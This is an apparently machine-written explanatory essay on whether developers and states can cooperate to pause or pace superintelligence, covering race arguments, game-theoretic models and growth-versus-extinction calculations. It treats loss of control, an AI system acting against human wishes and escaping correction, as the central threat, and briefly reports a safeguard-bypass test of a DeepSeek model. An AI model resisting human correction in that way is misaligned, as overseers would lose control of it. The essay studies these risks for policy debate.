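# Cooperation on AI development and the actors willing to gamble

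## The argument that someone will always take the risk

Cooperation on AI development is a formal or tacit agreement among the companies and governments building the most powerful AI systems to hold back part of that work. Proposals range from slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up (pacing) to an agreed halt to a defined kind of development until stated conditions hold (a moratorium). Supporters of these proposals worry most about superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it.

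In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly.

The commonest objection grants the danger and denies that any such agreement could last. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives it in brief: even a feasible pause would collapse, because the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a well-known version of the case in 2024. Written out in steps, it is this:

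1. Powerful AI offers a very large prize to whoever builds it first.
2. Building it early carries a risk of catastrophe for everyone, bystanders included.
3. At least one actor able to build it will accept that risk.
4. One such actor is enough.
5. So restraint by the others leaves the danger where it was and only hands over the prize.

Hardly anyone disputes that the prize is large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and adds the military and diplomatic leverage that an early lead might bring. But the losing side would share some of the benefits, since a drug that Chinese researchers find with AI will also cure Americans. In a race, each side gives up safety or time to reach more powerful AI first. The incentive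 to race comes from the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to win than to lose to a rival whose AI stays under control. Many in the industry believe that the first company with a self-improving system will pull permanently ahead. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* calls this unlikely, since the lead in AI models keeps changing hands and followers catch up fast. If the advantage is small, self-interest no longer favours haste, so judging the premise about the prize also means asking whether restraint can serve each side's own interest.

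The risk is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured it and surveys only collect opinions. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when a state races, based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on the scale of a permanent loss of human control. People who defend taking the gamble usually start from a low figure, which makes it look reasonable, but a high enough figure would deter even a purely selfish actor.

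The actors that might take the risk are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; states, above all the United States and China; and smaller groups, such as a start-up or a research team with far less money. Few can compete for now, because the work takes enormous amounts of compute, the specialised chips and computing work used to train and run AI systems. Roussel and colleagues give this reason for modelling only two players, though they expect that more players would make pausing rational in fewer situations. Amodei already writes of a "sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The premise that someone will always take the risk requires only one reckless actor, so it is hard to deny in the abstract. Testing it means asking what the leading companies and governments want,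 and whether penalties or rewards could change their minds.

An actor willing to gamble on building dangerous AI must still get the chips, hire the people, escape notice and finish before anyone stops it. One willing actor is therefore not necessarily enough to cause catastrophe, though it can seem obvious that it is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states in its title that one actor is enough, but only if that actor succeeds in building it. Holdouts are actors that refuse to join an agreement, or join and secretly break its terms. How many of them an agreement can survive is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on how well the other parties can detect and block prohibited work.

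The argument's conclusion has the most political force. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A 2023 essay in TIME describes the same worry about companies, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may decide the future. These warnings assume that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. It estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not draw on American models and methods. A slower leader gives them less to draw on. This is one writer's estimate, and the writer concedes that limits on American compute would erase a sizeable part of the lead.

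### Perfect and sufficient cooperation

The argument is persuasive largely because it conflates two standards of cooperation. Perfect cooperation requires every actor able to build the dangerous system to refrain. Sufficient cooperation requires only that enough actors refrain, and that they slow or stop the rest, so that nobody builds the system too early. If someone will always accept the risk, perfect cooperation is impossible, but sufficient cooperation could still be possible because an actor willing to build the system may fail. To rule out sufficient cooperation, a critic must also show that the holdout will succeed, and soon, despite the others' efforts to prevent it.

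In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complains of a habit of treating a rule as worthless unless it obstructs every dangerous project. She lists technologies that the world has held back even though they would probably be economically valuable. The most telling example is human genetic modification, which countries barely pursue even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Cooperation was not perfect, since someone in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison, but the practice still did not spread.

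The comparison is limited because a few gene-edited babies do not endanger the rest of the world, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence might. Keeping holdouts rare is therefore not enough, and the others have to delay every holdout long enough for the safety work to be done. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, thinks that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. ChinaTalk thinks that even an unaided China would trail by only 13 or 14 months. If Lifland is right, an agreement among American companies alone would fall well short, and China would have to take part. Someone who thinks one extra year of safety work is enough could accept a much smaller agreement.

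### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the dispute more precise. In this example, two AI developers, A and B, must each either build or pause. The tables rank the outcomes for each developer from 4 (most preferred) to 1 (least preferred), with A's ranking first in each pair.

People who think an agreement is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950. In the standard story, two suspects in separate rooms each decide whether to betray the other.

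| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A ranks building above pausing whatever B does, by 4 to 3 if B pauses and by 2 to 1 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and each ends with a 2, though a joint pause would have given each a 3. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, still starts from this game to model the United States and China, and finds that it settles into mutual sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

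In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to pause if it expects B to pause, and to build if it expects B to build. The game has two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a joint race, and both sides prefer the pause. Mistrust alone can still lead them to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest over superintelligence is this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues derive both games from one model, in which two countries move from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the shared harm from hurrying outweighs the expected gain from getting ahead.

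Deadlock is the simplest of the three and the worst for anyone who hopes for a treaty.

| Deadlock | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each side builds regardless of what the other does, and neither regrets it. Both prefer the race to a joint pause, so diplomats have no shared interest on which to base an agreement.

### Who gambles, and why

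A gambler is an actor that would keep building at a level of risk that would make the others stop. A tempted gambler has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. It would build alone if others paused, but prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing. An unconditional gambler has the preferences of a player in deadlock, and prefers everyone racing to everyone pausing.

Either type can spoil a stag hunt. Suppose A has the stag hunter's ranking and B is a tempted gambler. B builds whatever A does, so A, foreseeing this, builds too, and both end up with a 2. But if A can see B start, and B knows that A would then start as well, B can no longer build alone. It has to choose between a joint pause and a joint race, and it prefers the pause. Abraham and colleagues analyze a harsh version of this threat, called grim trigger, in which one breach sends both countries back to racing for good.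 The threat works when careful development is better than racing in the meantime and a breach is unlikely to produce the decisive system at once, since the cheat then has to face the renewed race. It doesn't deter an unconditional gambler, who prefers the race. The others would have to block that actor, or make building less attractive or pausing more attractive.

Some actors gamble because they think the risk is low. Ben Goertzel, a veteran of research on human-level AI, calls the thesis of Yudkowsky's book "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). Amodei holds a milder view. In a second essay, of 30 November 2026, he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was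 possible. His willingness to build therefore depends on his estimate of the risk, which evidence could in principle change. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it.

An actor can also accept the gloomier odds but value the prize very highly. Grace reports this motive among people she has talked to, who say that a later arrival of advanced AI may be fine for posterity but could mean that people alive now die just before medicine could have saved them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure existed, though he sees this as a reason for care as well as urgency.

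Other actors already see doing nothing as a bad option. In the region of Roussel and colleagues' model that they call Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races, because the trailing state sees a small chance of overtaking a careful leader and does not fear catastrophe enough to pass it up. Companies face a commercial version of this problem. *Data-centre slowdown* points out that their spending on compute puts them under pressure to show revenue soon.

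An actor with no appetite for risk may still build AI because it believes others will build it anyway. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, companies that agree a slowdown would be safer still refuse to go first, since every week of delay lets a rival win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. An actor with no other motive is a stag hunter that expects its partner to leave, and good enough assurance would bring it back. Without assurance, each company's haste strengthens the others' belief that their rivals won't wait. That haste is evidence that the companies are racing, but not that any of them gains by it. In Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), rival cities hurry to drag wooden horses through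 their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

Models in which each side chooses only once cannot produce an unconditional gambler. In the one-shot game of Abraham and colleagues, two hurrying countries get the same average prize as two careful ones, minus the shared loss from the danger, so hurrying together is always worse. Likewise, in the equations of Roussel and colleagues, when both states race, their odds of winning stay the same and only the chance of disaster grows. In both models someone eventually builds the AI, so a joint pause doesn't deprive anyone of the prize. But in the repeated game that grim trigger comes from, the countries also earn returns from lesser advances along the way. If hurrying together raises those returns by enough to outweigh the shared danger, each country prefers the joint race. For deadlock to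 arise, an actor must lose something by waiting. This is true of a leader who expects AI to save his own life and doubts that he will live to see a slower version, and of anyone who thinks the danger so slight that a year's delay means mostly a year of lost cures.

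## The case that the race cannot be stopped

As the stag hunt shows, mistrust alone can start a race that neither side wants. People who think no agreement can overcome this mistrust conclude that the careful side should stop hoping for an agreement and make sure it wins the race.

### Why a treaty might break

Aschenbrenner argued this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from military power. A state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, and could get through a century of military technology in less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had no more troops and tanks than Iraq but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000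 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because new sensors could find its submarines and small drones could sabotage its missiles. If AI systems greatly sped up AI research itself, a lead of a few months might be enough.

He also thinks China could compete. He expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips will, and in a decade China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could steal what it lacked, because American laboratories guarded their methods and models so poorly.

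In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could win with it, and he compares the problem to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. Neither could have gained much by secretly building more, since the other could still retaliate. An agreement to keep no warheads at all would be far more fragile, because the first country to cheat would face unarmed rivals. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a halt to superintelligence would be fragile for the same reason. Both sides would know that a secret crash programme could win everything, so each would have a reason to start before the other.

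Critics of restraint more often make a simpler point. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, objected to a proposed American ban because "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". That is probably true, but it is an argument only against stopping alone. Under a treaty, China would stop because it had agreed to and because others were watching. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger because it also applies to treaties, but it depends on how fast a small lead becomes unbeatable. If a party that cheated needed several years of undetected work to gain a decisive advantage, the others would have time to notice and respond.

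### Winning with time to spare

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States needs a lead of about two years to have time to be careful. It could then stop for six months at the most dangerous stage, or turn much of its compute over to safety research. A two-month lead would not leave enough time for this. He expects an agreement with China and other rivals, but only once the United States has clearly won. It would then offer them a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if they accepted limits on the technology.

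Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a related case for a democratic lead. The company believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but they would have to enforce their export controls on chips more strictly and stop Chinese developers from training models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. The paper cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

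On safety, Anthropic argues that close rivals push each other to release models before testing them properly, and make governments afraid to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese developers are careful enough to be trusted with the lead. Only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. When an American government testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures describe protection against misuse, not how either country's developers would behave with a system that might escape human control.

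Anthropic is less pessimistic about agreements than Aschenbrenner is. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and argues that they will go best if the United States has a large lead. It expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

The main difficulty with both plans is that the lead they require does not exist yet. ChinaTalk estimates that cutting Chinese developers off from American work would extend the current lead to little more than a year. Anthropic's measures might therefore reach the bottom of its own range, and Aschenbrenner's two years would take more than these measures. If the safety work took many years, as Lifland expects, the leader would also use up its lead and end up in a close race.

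### How competition wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of close race that people in this debate fear. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

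| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever causes it | 0 |

A team's enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if it does not mind who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions gains them little.

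Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the expected loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

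If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', weak teams take fewer safety precautions than strong ones. The equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader is very careful, the runner-up can do this and still have a fair chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its own precautions until the runner-up would no longer benefit from overtaking, which happens at a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*.

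Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and set µ at 2. With no information the formula gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams are completely safe and there is no disaster. With private information, a team of middling capability (*x* = 1) takes only half the possible precautions, and the overall risk of disaster is one in three. With public information, a leader that is 0.25 ahead takes a quarter of the precautions, and the overall risk is five in twelve. The same formulas give these risks for other cases with µ at 2:

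| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

Adding teams raises the danger because each team then has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to protect by being careful. The two best teams are also likely to be closer in capability. Enmity between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut corners that it would otherwise lack.

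In some cases, public information or extra teams lower the risk instead of raising it. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low, as in the last row. Extra teams can help when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

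The result on information does not show that inspection would undermine a treaty. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas treaty inspectors would check whether rivals have stopped. The model also gives teams no option to stop, because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues show how competition makes builders careless, but they leave open whether the builders could agree not to build.

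The model also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a fully hostile rival. It excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Most people would say human extinction is much worse than defeat, and the model can represent this because only the relative size of the payoffs matters. If a government considers extinction ten times as great a loss as defeat, with both measured from victory, its enmity is 0.1. In the table, two such governments run a risk of at most 10 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for two that consider defeat as bad as extinction.

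### A catastrophe that cancels out

In that model, teams are more careful when the potential catastrophe is worse. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that its severity may make no difference once a race is under way.

Tan compares two players at the moment when one of them could deploy a powerful AI. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of building the AI, π the probability that it is safe, and *D* the damage to each player if it isn't. Let *S* be the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are then:

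- for the leader, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would fall on everyone, whoever caused it, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the value of *D*.

The leader expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), a threshold that rises with the damage. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

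Suppose the prize is worth 10, building the AI costs 1, each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower −20, so each player wants to lead. If each would instead lose 200 in a catastrophe, the leader expects −33 and the follower −40. Both are worse off, but leading is still better by 7.

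Holding back from building AI does not protect a state from destruction if its rival goes ahead. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that holds its fire in a standoff survives. The risk of destruction therefore counts only against striking first, and more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

The problem gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player gives its own AI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a catastrophe would do damage of 100, leading is now worth an extra 10, because it replaces the rival's more dangerous system. The more this player fears a catastrophe, the keener it is to deploy first. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race and might speed it up.

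All of this assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts it with the work of Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins. If neither player deploys, there is no catastrophe and no prize, and both get 0, which is better than −13 or −20. If a player is unsure whether the rival will deploy, its expected payoff from waiting in the example is −20 multiplied by the chance that the rival does. Waiting is then better than leading when that chance is below 65 per cent. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 200, that threshold would be about 82 per cent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once the rival might hold back. Tan's result counts against expecting fear alone to end a race, but it does not rule out an agreement that gives each side good reason to think the other has stopped.

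### What winning would take

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the race to argue against racing. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that, as the United States got close, a nuclear-armed rival would therefore expect its deterrent to stop working soon. The rival would have a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

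They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, power use and movement of researchers would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have lost the safety margin that a lead was supposed to provide.

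Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which teams that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players don't face the real losses of a war, so they may fight more readily than governments would. Still, the players who fell behind evidently found the reasons for an attack persuasive, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

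Winning the race would bring further dangers. A lead of a few months can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, and researchers would then have the least time to develop ways of controlling it. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat every foreign army would have the same advantage over their own courts, legislature and voters, so winning a race meant to defend democracy might end democracy in the United States.

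For these reasons Katzke and Futerman treat the contest as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, so each state would need very little trust in the other, and even very imperfect inspections could be enough.

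The conclusion depends on the payoffs, however. If joint restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, each state has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If building alone is worth more than joint restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round each state does better to build even if it is sure the other will hold back.

### Whether winning brings domination

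Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of a decisive advantage to show what follows from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question that premise in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They point out that AI may improve through many small steps, none of which is decisive. A country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29.

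A lead of that size would be hard to build, because a follower can copy or steal what the leader has made. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, while only level five would keep out the best-equipped state hackers. A country falling far behind could also sabotage the leader's work. Even a very clever AI would need time to produce the large numbers of drones and other weapons an army needs. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, one country might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate.

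Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing harms the safety research that the racers rely on. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A test that shows a model to be dangerous is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

They sum up their case by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma one at a time:

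| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a stag hunt. The numbers show only the order of the outcomes. Counting the dangers of a joint race does not change the game, because a state would still do better by racing whatever its rival did. The only parts of the argument that change the game are the doubts about domination and the added benefits of cooperation. A racer who is sure that the winner will dominate can therefore accept everything said about the dangers and still want to race.

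Under their payoffs, racing is also still the better choice against a rival that races. They are unsure about this, because extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If extinction is much worse, both sides racing could be worse than being left behind, and holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races.

### What a racer can answer

The two replies are hard to use together. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to attack because the winner would dominate them, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. If that doubt is justified, rivals have less reason to start a war over AI, and racing is less dangerous. A racer could then aim for a lead large enough to bargain with but too small to provoke an attack, and Anthropic's continuing contest for advantage is close to this. But a racer who argues this way has to give up Aschenbrenner's case against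 treaties. He thinks a treaty would break because a few months of cheating could win everything, but cheating would gain much less in a contest that no one can win outright.

A racer who still believes in a decisive advantage can reply that attacking the United States would be nearly suicidal. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Their argument depends on the attacker believing it could keep the fighting limited. A government might believe that, but nobody can be confident of it in advance.

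The racer's best answer comes from Katzke and Futerman's own example. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the US government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of ruin to 20 per cent.

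The government in this example would change its mind and wait if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent, or if its own engineers were less than 80 per cent sure of keeping control. It would also wait if it thought extinction was more than twice as bad as domination and expected China to keep control of what it built.

Much therefore depends on how likely the rival is to race, and on whether anything can make that less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. In July 2025 they argued that a race to AGI had not begun, citing low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and developers who still published their models. The last of these signs has since weakened, as Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories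 seemed not to be publishing their best models.

Aschenbrenner allows that China's government may prove incompetent or may overregulate AI, but he thinks it wiser to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. Planning for the worst is sensible when the plan cannot cause it, but an American crash programme might provoke such an effort, because it would give Beijing the same reason to race that Aschenbrenner gives Washington.

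## The case for taking the gamble

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on having a rival. Another argument for building superintelligence soon would hold even if one careful government controlled all the AI in the world. Superintelligence might cure most diseases, lengthen lives and make people much richer, and people who die before it is built will get none of these benefits. Someone who accepts this argument can think the risk of catastrophe is large but still worth taking.

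### What delay would cost

Amodei often argues from medicine. Fortune (2025) reports that the cure rate for the illness that killed his father in 2006 rose from 50 per cent to roughly 95 per cent over the next three or four years. In an essay that ITPro summarises, Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of AI widely known, has since written the fullest version of this argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die anyway without the operation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called the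 current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because a healthy person can simply refuse to play.

If that comparison is right, some risk is worth taking. How much depends on what people would gain from success and how much they would value it.

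### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. He imagines a planner who decides how long to run a powerful AI on everyone's behalf. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 per cent, five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a small chance of killing everyone. Jones tries chances of 1 and 2 per cent a year, and says he made these figures up.

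To weigh growth against lives, the planner needs to measure both in the same units. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. At a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss of life from running AI for another year is worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent growth that AI brings, so the planner should run it. At a 2 per cent risk, the loss is 12 per cent, which is more than the growth, so the planner should never start.

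As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. At a 1 per cent risk, the planner should stop when a year of life has become worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much welfare people get from each level of consumption. Jones uses a standard family of these functions, in which a number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and death has a welfare of 0, his assumptions give:

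- for γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, welfare of 6 + log *c*
- for γ = 2, welfare of 7 − 1/*c*

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. A year of life is worth 6 + log *c* years of consumption, which reaches 10 when people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer than today.

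| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, people today have a welfare of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. A planner who stakes 6 to win at most 1 can't accept much risk. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

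In a second model, the AI either kills everyone as soon as the planner switches it on or is safe forever. Without the AI, consumption keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
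| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Raising welfare from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, which halves the gain and lowers the justifiable risk to one in 14, or about 7.1 per cent.

Longer lives can justify a larger gamble because each extra year brings a full year's welfare, while the welfare from extra wealth has a ceiling. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. At the discount rate he uses, this alone would justify a risk of 25 per cent, and unlimited wealth adds only a few percentage points. For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, the case for a large gamble therefore rests almost entirely on living longer.

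When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only unlimited wealth, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Much of that rise comes from his assumption of a constant birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent.

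The planner in these models treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk. He leaves out the possibility that safety research would reduce the risk if the planner waited. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses, and a correction in August 2025 revealed cases in which pausing is the best choice.

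### How long to wait

Bostrom counts years of life rather than consumption, and he counts only people already alive, so his calculation gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

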